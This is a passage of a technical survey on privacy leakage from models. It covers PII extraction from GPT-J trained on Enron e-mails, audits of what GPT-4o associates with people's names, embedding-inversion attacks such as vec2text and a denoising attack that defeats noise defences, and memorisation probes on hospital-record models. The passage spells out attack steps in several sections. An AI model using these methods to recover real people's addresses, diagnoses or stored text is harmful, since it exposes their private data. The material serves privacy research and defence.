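Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier studies substantially overestimated the risk from memorised personal details. Their results support this for the three models they tested, but they used fairly weak attacks. They took only one answer per prompt in the targeted probes and did not test attacks that use the model's parameters. They also studied only pre-training, and later training can make more details extractable, as in the assisted memorisation that Borkar and colleagues observed.

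*PII-Scope* (Nakka, Frikha and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when an attacker queries a model more than once. The researchers tested GPT-J, whose training data included the Enron e-mails. The usual list of targets for such tests has 3,333 people but only 404 e-mail domains, and the 30 most common domains cover 45% of the people. An attacker who knows these domains can guess many of the addresses, so the researchers kept only one person per domain. They set 64 people aside as examples the attacker might already know and tested the other 308.

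With a single query containing the true prefix, the hit rate rose from 1.0% for five tokens of context to 21.4% for 150. When the prompt gave only a name, the rate ranged from 0.3% to 3.9% depending on the wording. The most successful wording imitated the header of a forwarded Enron e-mail.

The next table shows the results of repeated queries, in which Nakka and colleagues varied the prompt or sampled different answers. They counted an attack as successful if at least one answer was right. The last column is for a version of GPT-J they fine-tuned on the Enron e-mails.

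| What the attacker knows | Queries per person | Best single query | Right at least once | Right at least once, fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text before the address | 256 | 15.6% | 39.0% | 73.1% |
| Name | 256 | 2.6% | 14.0% | 58.1% |
| Name, plus other people's names and addresses | 440 | 8.1% | 23.4% | 60.4% |
| Name, plus text before other people's addresses | 768 | 8.8% | 28.9% | 62.3% |

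The researchers report increases of up to fivefold, based on the rise from 2.6% to 14.0%. However, the 2.6% comes from random sampling. The best single query with only a name reached 3.9% when the model always chose the most probable token, and 14.0% is about 3.6 times that.

An attacker can also use recovered e-mail addresses to find more. In another experiment, the attacker trained a soft prompt, a short list of embeddings placed before the ordinary prompt, on known pairs of names and addresses. After each round, the attacker added the newly recovered pairs and retrained the soft prompt. Average hit rates for the four templates were between 4.0% and 7.3% after the first round and between 8.3% and 10.5% after the tenth. This attack requires access to the model's parameters and a way to check each guess, such as sending an e-mail to the address.

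An attacker who has up to 256 answers for Marta and cannot check them doesn't know which one is right. Ranking them would help, but the top-ranked address would sometimes be wrong. The share of people whose address the attacker could identify is therefore lower than the share for whom the model was right at least once.

More queries also allow more guesses. Combining ten common ways of turning a name into an email address with 25 popular domains gives 250 guesses, about as many as the attacker's queries. Keeping one person per domain makes such guesses less likely to succeed, since most of the 308 domains cannot be popular. But the researchers did not run the same attack on people absent from the training data, so their results don't show how much of the 14.0% came from memorisation.

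Other evidence suggests that memory accounts for some of the successful extraction. When Luo and colleagues ran their true-prefix probe on GPT-J and the Enron e-mails, the average overlap was 0.77 for hits and 0.55 for misses, a much smaller gap than in their multilingual models. Clues in the prompt therefore explain less of GPT-J's success. Zhang and Mireshghallah also recovered addresses that do not follow common patterns.

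The Enron e-mails are unusually exposed, however. An address can appear many times because people reply to and forward each other's messages, and many websites host copies of the corpus. A contact page that appears once in a web crawl is probably much safer. The risk rises when an organisation fine-tunes a model on its own unsanitised records, as the last column of the table shows.

Most of these tests used base models, which readily continue any text. Chatbots normally answer the user's request instead and may refuse to give personal details, but researchers have also extracted training text from production chatbots.

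### Asking a model about ordinary people

Character overlap measures only one kind of clue. The name "Marta" has few letters in common with the word "female", but it makes her sex easy to guess. For attributes like this, an auditor needs another way to tell memorisation from inference.

Staufer and Morehouse (2026), in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, built a browser tool called LMP2 that lets people test what a model associates with their own name. It covers 50 details, from eye colour to criminal convictions, and works with commercial models whose parameters are secret. For each detail, the tool does the following:

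1. It puts the name into up to five differently worded sentences, such as "Marta Oyelaran lives in".
2. It ends each sentence with the first two characters of the true answer, or with one of 20 random pairs of characters, and asks the model to correct the fragment.
3. It ranks the resulting answers, mainly by how often each one occurs.
4. It calculates a confidence score, which is high when one answer dominates.

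The first test covered eight models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini Flash 2.0 and Grok-3, and used the names of 100 famous people and 100 invented names. Confidence was generally higher for the famous people. GPT-4o and GPT-5 gave famous people's dates of birth with a precision of at least 0.83. A date of birth is hard to guess even with the first two digits supplied, so the models must have learned these dates from text.

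High confidence did not mean an answer was right. Many models repeatedly answered "ambidextrous" when asked about handedness and "+1" when asked about a phone number. The confidence gap between famous and invented people may also be partly due to the method. Invented people have no true answers, so their prompts presumably contained only random characters, while prompts about famous people also contained real hints.

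The researchers then let 303 residents of the European Union test GPT-4o on details of their choice. The participants judged 45% of the model's top answers correct.

| Detail | Top answer correct |
|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 94% |
| Number of people killed | 88% (7 of 8) |
| Sexual orientation | 84% |
| Native language | 77% |
| Eye colour | 72% |
| Place of residence | 29% |
| Occupation | 7% |
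| Date of birth | 4% |
| Medical condition | 0% (0 of 9) |
| Phone number | 0% (0 of 4) |

The clearest example of the problem is in the second row, where GPT-4o was right for seven of the eight people who tested whether it knew how many people they had killed, presumably because it answered "0". Those correct answers are not evidence that it had memorised their records. Most of the other details with high scores have only a few common values or are easy to infer from a name. The model almost always failed on details that a stranger could not guess, such as a date of birth, although very few people tested their phone number or a medical condition.

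Staufer and Morehouse give two reasons to think that guessing is not the whole explanation. First, GPT-4o was also fairly accurate for people with less common traits, such as blue eyes. A model that always gave the most common answer would get these wrong. But some of the prompts for a blue-eyed participant ended in "bl", which could have led the model to answer "blue". To rule this out, the researchers would need to repeat the test without including letters from the correct answer in the prompts.

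Second, the model was right about 60.8% of the details that participants had seen or put online, compared with 32.2% of other details. This comparison mixes different kinds of detail. Most participants said their sex was online, and sex is easy to guess. Most also said their occupation was online, and GPT-4o was right about only 7% of occupations. A fairer test would compare the model's accuracy on occupation for people whose occupation is listed online and for those whose occupation is not.

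The results for names suggest that inference contributed heavily to the model's accuracy. Accuracy was 50.3% for participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background and 28.4% for those who thought it did not. It was 45.6% for rare names and 50.0% for common ones, though a rare name should make it easier to connect a person with a memorised record.

The tool subtracts the model's answers about "this person" to correct for answers the model would give about anyone. This removes a general tendency to answer that eyes are brown, but not what the model infers from a Portuguese surname. In *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*, Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that their method cannot determine whether a correct answer came from data about that individual or from many similar cases. They describe the findings as interim results of an ongoing study.

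Outsiders don't know what GPT-4o was trained on, so they cannot settle the question by comparing people who appear in its training data with similar people who don't.

### Why a correct guess can still do harm

A person can suffer the same harm whether a model memorised a fact or inferred it, such as when a landlord asks a chatbot about an applicant's sexual orientation and receives the right answer. Staufer and Morehouse argue that regulators should look at what a model consistently outputs about a named person, whether or not it is true. A false claim about a criminal conviction, for example, could seriously damage somebody's reputation.

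The participants considered only 4% of the answers a violation of their privacy, perhaps because few chose sensitive details. Even so, 72% said they would want popular models to erase or correct personal data generated about them.

The distinction between memory and inference matters more to a developer, because the remedies differ. If a model memorised Marta's phone number, removing every copy from the training text and retraining would prevent the leak. This would not stop a model from guessing marta.oyelaran@gmail.com, because it could have learned the pattern from thousands of other people's addresses. The developer would have to filter the model's output or train it to decline such requests, and neither would stop an attacker from guessing the address without the model.

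## Recovering text from stored embeddings

Many organisations that train models on their documents also store the documents as embeddings in a search database. An attacker who copies the database may be able to turn the embeddings back into text. Researchers call this embedding inversion.

Such databases have become common with retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds the stored passages most relevant to a question and adds them to a language model's prompt. Some organisations send only the embeddings to the company that runs the search, because they assume that no one can learn anything about the text from a list of numbers.

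### Why a search vector keeps so much of the text

Each embedding, or vector, has the same length whatever the passage. To search, the software embeds the question too and looks for the stored vectors with the highest cosine similarity to it. For two vectors u and v this is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction. A clinic's search for "Fabry disease" works only if notes about Fabry disease have different vectors from otherwise similar notes about diabetes. The vector therefore has to reflect the diagnosis and any other detail that somebody might search for.

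A vector has ample room to preserve a text's exact wording, although search does not require it. According to The Gradient's *Do text embeddings perfectly encode text?*, a vector of 768 numbers, stored at 32 bits each, has 24,576 bits. If the vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, a text of 32 tokens needs at most 480 bits, about a fiftieth of that. An arbitrary sequence of more than about 1,600 tokens would not fit. In practice, recovery becomes difficult at much shorter lengths.

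### How vec2text works

The best-known inversion method is vec2text, which Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, introduced. The attacker needs the target vector and a way to run new texts through the embedding model that produced it. The attack then works as follows:

1. The attacker embeds millions of public passages and trains a model to write a passage from its vector. This model makes a first guess at the hidden text.
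2. The attacker embeds the guess and compares its vector with the target.
3. A second model, the corrector, receives both vectors, the difference between them and the words of the guess. It writes a new guess.
4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 up to 50 times. The strongest version keeps several guesses in each round, choosing those whose vectors are closest to the target.

Suppose vectors had only two numbers, and the target vector was (0.6, 0.8) while the guess had the vector (0.8, 0.6). Their cosine similarity is 0.96, and the target minus the guess is (−0.2, 0.2). The corrector has learned from its training examples which changes of wording tend to move a vector in that direction.

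In one example, the hidden text was a sentence about the glass artist Nabo Gass. The first guess had the right name, and later rounds corrected the details.

| Round | Date of birth in the guess | Place in the guess | Similarity to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 August 1974 | Erlangen | 0.85 |
| 2 | 18 August 1954 | Egeland | 0.99 |
| 3 | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen | 0.99 |
| 4 | 25 August, 1954 (exact text) | Ebingen | 1.00 |

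Recovery depends heavily on embedding each new guess. When only one guess was kept per round, a corrector that used these embeddings recovered 52.0% of texts exactly after 50 rounds, compared with 4.2% for one that did not. The first guess matters much less, since starting from random tokens gave almost the same result as starting from the trained model's guess.

The comparison also lets the attacker check the answer. Morris and colleagues found no sign that different texts share a vector, so a similarity of exactly 1 practically confirms the guess. Someone who extracts an e-mail address from a language model usually has no comparable way to confirm it.

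### From the first results to commercial models in 2026

Earlier attacks had recovered some of the words in a text but almost never the whole text in order. Vec2text recovered 92% of 32-token Wikipedia passages exactly from the vectors of GTR-base, an open model from Google. For text-embedding-ada-002, a commercial OpenAI model, the rate was 60.9% for web passages of about 32 tokens and 8.0% for passages of about 81 tokens.

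The researchers also tested Vec2text on the MIMIC-III notes into which Lehman and colleagues had put invented names. They cut each note to 32 tokens and kept only notes that contained a name. Vec2text recovered 89% of the full names, although it reproduced only 26% of the notes exactly. It did worst on specific medical terms such as "hypoxic".

In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis and Langerak (2025) repeated the experiments with the original team's released inversion models. They confirmed the main result, recovering 94% of the Wikipedia passages exactly, and matched the 8% for longer passages. Results on other kinds of text were less consistent. The next table uses BLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 how well sequences of words match.

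| Text | Average length in tokens | BLEU, 2023 study | BLEU, 2025 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora questions | 16 | 95.5 | 95.1 |
| Signal1M, a news collection | 24 | 80.7 | 57.7 |
| Web passages | 72 | 59.6 | 58.1 |
| Biomedical papers | 127 | 22.8 | 8.6 |
| TREC-News articles | 128 | 14.5 | 7.9 |

Seputis and Langerak suspect that the original team used better-trained versions for some tests. They also note that some of the original team's samples had as few as 90 texts.

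The attack also worked on some leaked passwords, which have little meaning for an embedding model to represent. It recovered 36% of the easy passwords, 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones from the OpenAI model's vectors, but none from GTR-base's. An organisation therefore can't assume that phone numbers or record numbers are safe just because they carry no meaning.

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tested two newer commercial models. They used 800 samples from each of five categories of English text, all 60 to 80 characters long. The table gives the share of samples that vec2text recovered exactly, ignoring capitalisation and spaces at either end.

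| Text | GTR-base | Mistral's mistral-embed | OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8% | 31.6% | 47.4% |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 18.5% | 24.5% |
| The general instructions, reworded | 8.1% | 12.6% | 19.8% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 9.9% | 14.4% |
| Short pieces of code | 6.0% | 7.0% | 9.8% |

The 47.4% for health-related texts applies to chatbot requests that contained words such as "symptom" or "vaccine", not to medical records. Many of these requests probably began with stock phrases that are easy to guess. The study had no baseline without the target vector, so its results can't show how much guessing contributed. It also did not count how many names or other sensitive details were recovered in texts that were not reproduced exactly.

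However, these rates probably understate what a determined attacker could recover. Elaasar and Lopes allowed only five rounds of correction and kept one guess per round. In the 2023 experiments on OpenAI's older model, keeping several guesses had raised exact recovery of short passages from 14.8% to 60.9%. The new attack also needed only modest computing power. Training the two models used against text-embedding-3-small took about 62 hours on five graphics processors.

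### Longer texts and weaker attackers

All of these tests used short texts, and none of the vec2text experiments went beyond 128 tokens. Organisations commonly embed much longer passages, and a vector of fixed size can preserve less detail from each sentence as the passage grows. For web passages of about 81 tokens, vec2text got most of the words right but recovered only 8% of the passages exactly. An attacker who wants a name does not need the whole passage, so the exact recovery rate understates the risk for longer texts. These studies did not test how often names can be recovered from passages of several hundred tokens.

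Inversion models can also be sensitive to the texts they trained on. Seputis and Langerak found that the released model for longer passages recovered only 4.8% of web passages that they had cut to 32 tokens. The original result was 60.9%, but it came from an unreleased model trained for that length. The same released model did very well on Quora questions, which are also short, so length alone does not explain the drop. Perhaps the model had trouble with passages that broke off in the middle.

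Vec2text also assumes that the attacker knows which embedding model produced the vectors and can query it. This is often realistic, because many organisations use the same few models and anyone can pay to query a commercial one. But the attacker has to train a new inversion model for each embedding model, on about five million embedded passages.

*Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) introduces ZSinvert, a method that needs no separate training for each embedding model. An ordinary language model proposes next words, and the attacker keeps the partial texts whose vectors are closest to the target. The language model then writes variations on the best result, and the search repeats. A correction model, trained once, can improve the recovered wording whichever embedding model was used. Inverting one web passage took 90 seconds on a single graphics processor.

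The reconstructions are rougher than those from vec2text. For web passages, the F1 score for word overlap with the original was between 50 and 60 out of 100. For Enron e-mails cut to 32 tokens, GPT-4 classified over 80% of the reconstructions as leaking information about the original. The criterion was whether they leaked any information at all, so a reconstruction that revealed only the topic could count.

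An attacker may not even need to query the model. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, developed vec2vec, which translates vectors from an unknown embedding model into those of a known one. It needs a large set of vectors from each model, but the two sets can come from entirely different texts. The training has three main aims:

- a second network should be unable to tell translated vectors from real ones
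- translating a vector there and back should return the original
- passages with similar vectors before translation should still have similar vectors afterwards.

Vectors from one embedding model can be translated into vectors for another because different models arrange the same meanings in similar patterns. In one test, researchers translated vectors of passages from the kind of text used in training, then checked whether the nearest of 8,192 real vectors from the second model belonged to the same passage. It did for 82% to 100% of passages, depending on the pair of models.

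With medical records, the results ranged from 1% to 100%. Translation was perfect between GTE and Stella, two models whose vectors are already very similar, but much less accurate for most other pairs. Jha and colleagues conclude that translated vectors reveal enough to classify a document and infer some of its attributes, which is less than recovering its exact text. Their main experiments used a million vectors from each model, more than a small clinic's database would contain.

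### One note before and after scrubbing

In an invented example, a clinic holds the note "Marta Oyelaran of Dunmoor has Fabry disease and asked about her next infusion." A scrubber replaces the name with the word NAME but misses the town, and the clinic embeds both the original and the scrubbed version.

| Detail | Can an attacker recover it from the original note's vector? | And from the scrubbed note's vector? |
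|---|---|---|
| Marta Oyelaran | Yes | No |
| Dunmoor | Yes | Yes |
| Fabry disease | Yes | Yes |
| The patient is a woman | Yes | Yes, from "her" |

An embedding model cannot add information that was missing from its input. If another woman in Dunmoor had the same disease and the same question, the two scrubbed notes would be identical, and so would their vectors. No inversion method could then recover which woman a vector came from, and any name in the output would be made up.

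The town and the diagnosis are different, because they were in the text that the clinic embedded. In *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks*, Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues (2026) tested an attack on unprotected vectors. It recovered 70% of the diseases in MIMIC-III notes and 68% of the cities in a synthetic dataset of personal details. A rare disease may be harder to recover than a common one, since vec2text predicts frequent words better. But an attacker who suspects Fabry disease can embed a version of the note that mentions it and see whether the similarity to the stored vector rises.

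If Marta is the only person in Dunmoor with Fabry disease, anyone who knows this can identify her from the recovered text, because her town and diagnosis are indirect identifiers. Storing the scrubbed note as a vector gives it no extra protection, but an attacker who recovers the text learns no more than a reader of the note would.

If the clinic embeds its notes before scrubbing them, the vectors may still reveal the names afterwards. It has to embed the scrubbed notes and delete the old vectors, including those in backups.

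### Noise as a defence, and an attack that removes it

A simple defence is to add a small random number to each number in a vector before storing it. Exact recovery depends on small differences between vectors, whereas search mostly depends on larger ones. Morris and colleagues tested this defence by adding normally distributed noise to GTR-base vectors. They measured search quality with nDCG@10, which is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results.

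| Standard deviation of the noise | Search quality | BLEU of the recovered text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.302 | 80.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.302 | 72.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.296 | 10.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

Adding noise of 0.01 to embeddings reduced search quality by only 2% but stopped vec2text from recovering most texts. Ten times as much noise made search useless. Seputis and Langerak confirmed this pattern and found that rounding each number in an embedding to 8 bits also makes text harder to recover. Across five datasets, rounding lowered the recovered text's BLEU scores from 36–63 to 16–27, while search quality hardly changed.

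Both tests used an attacker who had not prepared for the defence. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who has prepared for it. It assumes that the attacker's own queries to the model also return only noisy vectors, so ordinary vec2text compares a noisy target with a noisy guess. At a noise level of 0.01, the noise moves a vector of 768 numbers by about 0.28 and the difference between two such vectors by about 0.39. As the guess improves, this noise hides its remaining errors.

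Their solution, DAEI, first trains a network to remove noise. Normally this requires clean examples, which the attacker does not have. But if y is the noisy vector, z the clean one, d the number of values in each and σ the noise level, a result by the statistician Charles Stein gives the average error of a denoiser h without z:

average of |h(y) − z|² = average of [ |h(y) − y|² + 2σ² · div h(y) − dσ² ]

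The term div h(y) measures how strongly the denoiser's output responds to small changes in its input. For a denoiser that changes nothing, the first term is 0 and div h(y) is d, so the formula gives dσ², the average squared size of the noise. The attacker can train the network to minimise the right-hand side using only noisy vectors. DAEI then trains the network further together with the inversion model, and cleans both the target and each guess before comparing them.

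| Attack on texts of up to 32 tokens | BLEU, GTR-base | BLEU, GTE-base |
|---|---|---|
| Vec2text trained on noisy vectors | 19 | 12 |
| DAEI on noisy vectors | 49 | 32 |
| Vec2text on clean vectors | 63 | 44 |

On noisy embeddings, DAEI scored about three-quarters as high as the attack did without noise. It still reached a BLEU of 40 on GTR-base when the researchers doubled the noise without retraining. Hiding the noise level would not help much, because an attacker can embed the same text ten times and estimate the level to within about 1%. The researchers did not count recovered names or other personal details, so these scores cannot be converted into a share of people exposed.

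In tests by Wang and colleagues, ZSinvert found texts with vectors similar to the target but recovered few of the actual words, with a BLEU of about 1. This qualifies the earlier claim by Zhang and colleagues that their method remains effective at a noise level of 0.01. ZSinvert may still reveal what a passage is about.

### Adding more noise where it matters

SPARSE, Tsai and colleagues' proposed defence, lets data owners choose what to protect. A clinic, for example, may care more about hiding diagnoses than dates. SPARSE takes sentences that contain the chosen words, removes those words and learns which numbers in the vector best distinguish the two versions. It then adds more noise to those numbers and less to the others, whereas ordinary noise affects every part of the vector equally.

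The method has a version of differential privacy in which the protection depends on the distance between two vectors. If M adds the noise and x and x′ are two possible vectors, then for every set O of outputs

Pr[M(x) ∈ O] ≤ e^(ε · distance(x, x′)) · Pr[M(x′) ∈ O]

With ε = 10, the factor is about 2.7 for vectors 0.1 apart and about 22,000 for vectors 1 apart. The guarantee therefore makes similar passages hard to tell apart but allows an attacker to distinguish very different ones. These values of ε are not comparable with those used when training a model with differential privacy.

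The next table shows how often vec2text recovered each kind of detail at ε = 10. The cities come from synthetic text and the other details from MIMIC-III notes.

| Detail | No protection | Equal noise | SPARSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 88% | 43% | 28% |
| Symptom | 83% | 38% | 29% |
| Disease | 70% | 23% | 18% |
| City | 68% | 33% | 29% |
| Age | 58% | 32% | 29% |

SPARSE did better than equal noise for every kind of detail, but often by only a few percentage points. It also made search much worse. On a set of financial questions, SPARSE reduced search quality by 30% at the same ε, compared with 35% for equal noise. With ε = 20, search quality fell by less than 3%, but the attack still recovered 53% of the sensitive words, down from 77%.

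Details that the owner did not choose get much less protection. When the researchers protected particular weekdays, recovery of those words fell by 76%, but recovery of unrelated words fell by only 12%. A clinic that protected only names would leave most of the information about Marta's diagnosis and town in the vector. The researchers tested no attacks with a denoising step like DAEI's, so their leakage figures may be too low for an attacker who prepares for the noise.

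### Why a recovered passage need not be training data

An inversion attack recovers text given to an embedding model. It does not by itself show what the model was trained on. For example, someone could write a sentence today, embed it with a model released years ago and recover it from the vector.

Lehman and colleagues trained BERT models on hospital notes with invented names and could not reliably tell from the models which names the notes contained. Vec2text, however, could recover 89% of the names from embeddings of the same collection because the names were in the embedded text. Its inversion model had trained on Wikipedia passages, and there is no reason to think that GTR-base, the embedding model, had ever trained on the notes.

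An organisation therefore has to assess its search database separately from its trained models. An auditor who recovers a patient's note from a stored vector has found a leak in the database, but has no evidence that the scrubber failed on the training set. The auditor would need a different test to learn whether the embedding model retained anything about its training records, such as a membership comparison or a probing classifier (a small model trained to predict a chosen attribute from the embeddings).

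## Probing a model's internal representations for traces of training records

Extraction probes and most membership scores judge a model by its output, but a model can hold information that it does not output. An auditor with access to the model's embeddings or hidden states can search them with a probing classifier:

1. The auditor picks an attribute, such as whether a patient has depression, and removes every explicit mention of it from a set of records.
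2. The auditor runs each record through the model and saves the embedding. The model's parameters do not change.
3. The auditor trains a small classifier to predict the attribute from the embeddings.
4. The auditor tests the classifier on records that it did not train on.

The classifier is often a logistic regression. It multiplies each number in the embedding h by a learned weight, adds a constant b and turns the sum into a probability:

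probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, (0.8, −0.2), and the probe has learned the weights (2, 1) and the constant −0.5. The sum is 1.6 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.9, which gives a probability of 71%.

### Controls for ordinary medical prediction

A successful probe is evidence of memorisation only if the auditor can rule out other explanations. For example, a probe might correctly predict that a patient has Fabry disease after the auditor has removed the diagnosis from her record. But the record may still list an infusion that doctors give only for that disease, and any model that has learned enough medicine would represent the connection, whether or not it trained on her record.

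| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Run the probe on patients the model never trained on | The model infers the attribute from general medical patterns |
| Train a classifier on the raw records, without the model | The records themselves give the attribute away |
| Repeat the test with a similar model that did not train on the record | This particular record is easy to interpret |
| Train the probe on shuffled labels | The test procedure produces good scores from noise |

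The first control is still needed after step 4, because the records in that step are new to the probe but the model may have trained on all of them. If a probe has an AUC of 0.82 on the model's training patients and 0.81 on comparable patients held out of that training, nearly all of its success comes from ordinary prediction.

A probe can also be trained to predict membership in the training data. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) trained a probe at each layer of open language models to separate training texts from held-out ones. It counted a result only if the probe beat a classifier that saw just the text, and if a probe with shuffled labels stayed at chance. Hidden states revealed membership for data from both pre-training and later training stages, though the strength of the signal varied.

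### Embedding tests on a hospital model

*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) reports six tests on EHRMamba2, a model trained on MIMIC-IV, a newer release of the de-identified Boston hospital records. The model reads coded events instead of free text. Each patient's record is a sequence of codes for diagnoses, prescriptions and laboratory results, with markers for the time between them. The model can produce an embedding of a record or predict how it continues.

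For the probing test, the researchers embedded the first 10, 20 or 50 codes of each record. They trained probes to predict three kinds of sensitive diagnosis: infectious diseases such as HIV, substance abuse, and mental health conditions. They trained some probes on held-out patients and others on part of the model's own training data. The AUCs were all between 0.50 and 0.57, and they concluded that sensitive information is difficult to extract from the embeddings.

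The probes may have been too weak. Half of the 36 reported AUCs are exactly 0.500, which is the score of a probe that gives every patient the same answer. When the same model continued records from their first 50 codes, its predictions of these diagnoses had AUCs of 0.72 to 0.75. The model computes those predictions from its internal state, which must therefore contain more information than the probes found.

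The researchers checked that their method can detect memorisation by building a toy model in which one number in the embedding recorded a memorised fact. The probe found it with an AUC of 0.88 to 0.93. A real model probably spreads such a fact over many numbers, which would make it harder to find.

Tonekaboni and colleagues also tested for membership, using the average log-probability of the least likely codes in each record, much like Min-K%. Across 10,000 records, training patients scored slightly higher than held-out ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence of privacy, because scores that use no reference model, like this one, can miss real traces of training.

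### What the model predicts from longer prompts

Two further tests used the codes that EHRMamba2 generates. One measured the distance between generated and real records, based on the codes' medical similarity and timing. Longer prompts reduced this distance on average. The closest matches were short records full of routine laboratory tests, mostly with normal results, so a close match did not mean the model had revealed anything sensitive.

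The other test targeted sensitive diagnoses. The researchers removed codes directly related to the diagnosis from the prompt and generated many continuations. They flagged a patient if more than 30% of the continuations contained the diagnosis.

| Diagnosis | AUC, age only | AUC, 10 codes | AUC, 50 codes | Patients flagged with 50 codes | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 23 | 41% |
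| Substance abuse | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 162 | 58% |
| Mental health | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 202 | 72% |

Given only a patient's age, the model flagged nobody. Given 50 codes, its flags were right far more often than chance, since only 5% to 7% of patients had each kind of diagnosis. But it still flagged only 2% of the patients with infectious diseases and 11% of those with mental health conditions.

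An attacker who already knows 50 entries in someone's medical record can therefore sometimes learn another. But a doctor could also guess better with 50 entries than with ten. The researchers did not report the same figures for held-out patients, so the table cannot show whether training on these patients made a difference.

### A low CD8 count and a history of falls

For one flagged patient, the prompt included a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell, and the model predicted HIV in more than 30% of the continuations. Tonekaboni and colleagues regard this as reasonable medical inference. The test's presence in the record is also a clue, because doctors often count immune cells to monitor HIV.

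The other prompt described a 48-year-old with a history of falls who was transferred to the emergency department and soon discharged. The model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of the continuations. The researchers saw no relevant cue in the prompt and marked the case as a failure that needed further investigation.

This case is suspicious, but it does not establish memorisation. Falls in middle age can suggest heavy drinking, and 31% is barely above the threshold. A direct check would be to retrain the model without this patient's record and give it the same prompt. If it still predicted alcohol abuse about 31% of the time, the record could not be the reason.

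The researchers used a check that takes less work, changing only the patient's age in flagged prompts. If a small change in age makes the diagnosis disappear, the model may be recognising one person. In the two cases they describe in detail, one of hepatitis C and one of alcohol abuse, the predictions were similar for patients of similar ages. The probability of alcohol abuse fell for much older patients, as we would expect if the model had learned a general pattern.

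Changing part of an input to see whether the prediction changes revealed memorisation in the toy model. The model always produced a particular rare digit when a sequence began with the memorised pair of digits, but did so only about 2.5% of the time when the researchers changed the first digit. However, a real model might recognise a patient by an unusual series of laboratory results. Changing the patient's age would not disrupt that, so a stable prediction does not rule out memorisation.

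Finally, Tonekaboni and colleagues tested groups whose members are easier to identify. The model flagged no patients aged 85 or over. They also prompted it with codes that occur only once in the training data. Two of these led to worrying predictions, but they were the codes for sedative dependence and a mild manic episode, so the prompts already contained the kind of information the test was meant to protect.

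### A label that medicine cannot predict

Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) added the missing comparisons in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*. They trained a 49.5-million-parameter model on the coded records of 228,508 MIMIC-IV patients and also ran every test on held-out patients.

The model reconstructed the next 100 codes better when given more codes as context, up to 400, for both training and held-out patients. It did better on training patients by at most 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points. Without held-out patients for comparison, an auditor could have mistaken the whole improvement for memorisation.

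The researchers also tried to extract depression diagnoses. They gave the model just enough of each record to distinguish it from every other record in the training data, so the prompts contained few medical clues. At the best checkpoint, depression appeared in 16.4% of continuations for training patients with the diagnosis and in 16.8% for held-out patients with it. For patients without depression, the figures were 11.0% and 12.0%. A model that had memorised many of these diagnoses should have produced them more often for training patients. The test could still miss some memorisation, because the continuations may have been too short to reach the diagnosis.

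In their most informative test, the researchers trained a second model after adding a canary, a random label of A or B, to the end of every patient's record. Nothing about a patient's health can predict the label, so a model that recovers the labels must have memorised something about individual patients.

| Model | AUC for the label, training patients | AUC, held-out patients |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 0.512 | 0.503 |
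| Best checkpoint | 0.549 | 0.500 |
| Final checkpoint | 0.548 | 0.498 |
| Model overfitted to 1,000 patients | 1.000 | 0.500 |

The full model had memorised a little about its patients as a group, but it strongly favoured the right label for very few of them. The overfitted model shows that the test would have detected strong memorisation. Stibbe and colleagues caution that the result concerns an artificial label in a separately trained model. It does not show how many real diagnoses the original model would reveal.

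### Attention patterns

Membership attacks can also use a model's internal signals. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each layer contains several attention heads. For every token, a head weights the tokens in its context according to how much each should influence the result. In *AttenMIA*, Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues (2026) hypothesised that these weights follow more regular patterns for texts from the training data than for other texts.

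One attack measures how each head's attention weights change from one layer to the next. Another version measures how they change when the attacker drops tokens, replaces them or puts unrelated text in front. The attacker then trains a small neural network on labelled examples to distinguish records that were in the training data from those that were not.

Zaree and colleagues' attack trains a network on a model's attention weights. On 32-token texts from WikiMIA, the attack on a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model reached an AUC of 0.996 and identified 87.9% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. The best earlier attack had an AUC of 0.922 and identified 13.3%. However, word counts alone can separate WikiMIA's members from its non-members. Attention weights depend on the words in the text, so the network can learn the same differences. Zaree and colleagues report no text-only baseline.

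Zaree and colleagues also tested Pythia models on MIMIR, a benchmark by Duan and colleagues that has several versions. Against the model with 6.9 billion parameters, the AUC ranged from 0.71 on general web pages to 1.0 on code and mathematics problems. They do not name the version they used, but it was probably a filtered one, because their plain perplexity baseline had an AUC of 0.64 on Wikipedia pages. That is close to what Duan and colleagues found after filtering out overlapping non-members, and far above their near-chance result for randomly split pages. A word-counting classifier can also do well on a filtered version.

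Zaree and colleagues also found that their attack worked almost equally well on Pythia models trained on deduplicated data. They conclude that deduplication offers little protection, but a classifier that detected differences between the texts would give the same result, because the texts had not changed.

Their explanation of the signal is also inconsistent. They report in one passage that attention shifts more for members when the text changes, but in another they describe members' attention as more stable. The high scores may partly reflect real evidence of membership, but the experiments cannot show how much.

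### Drift after a gradient step

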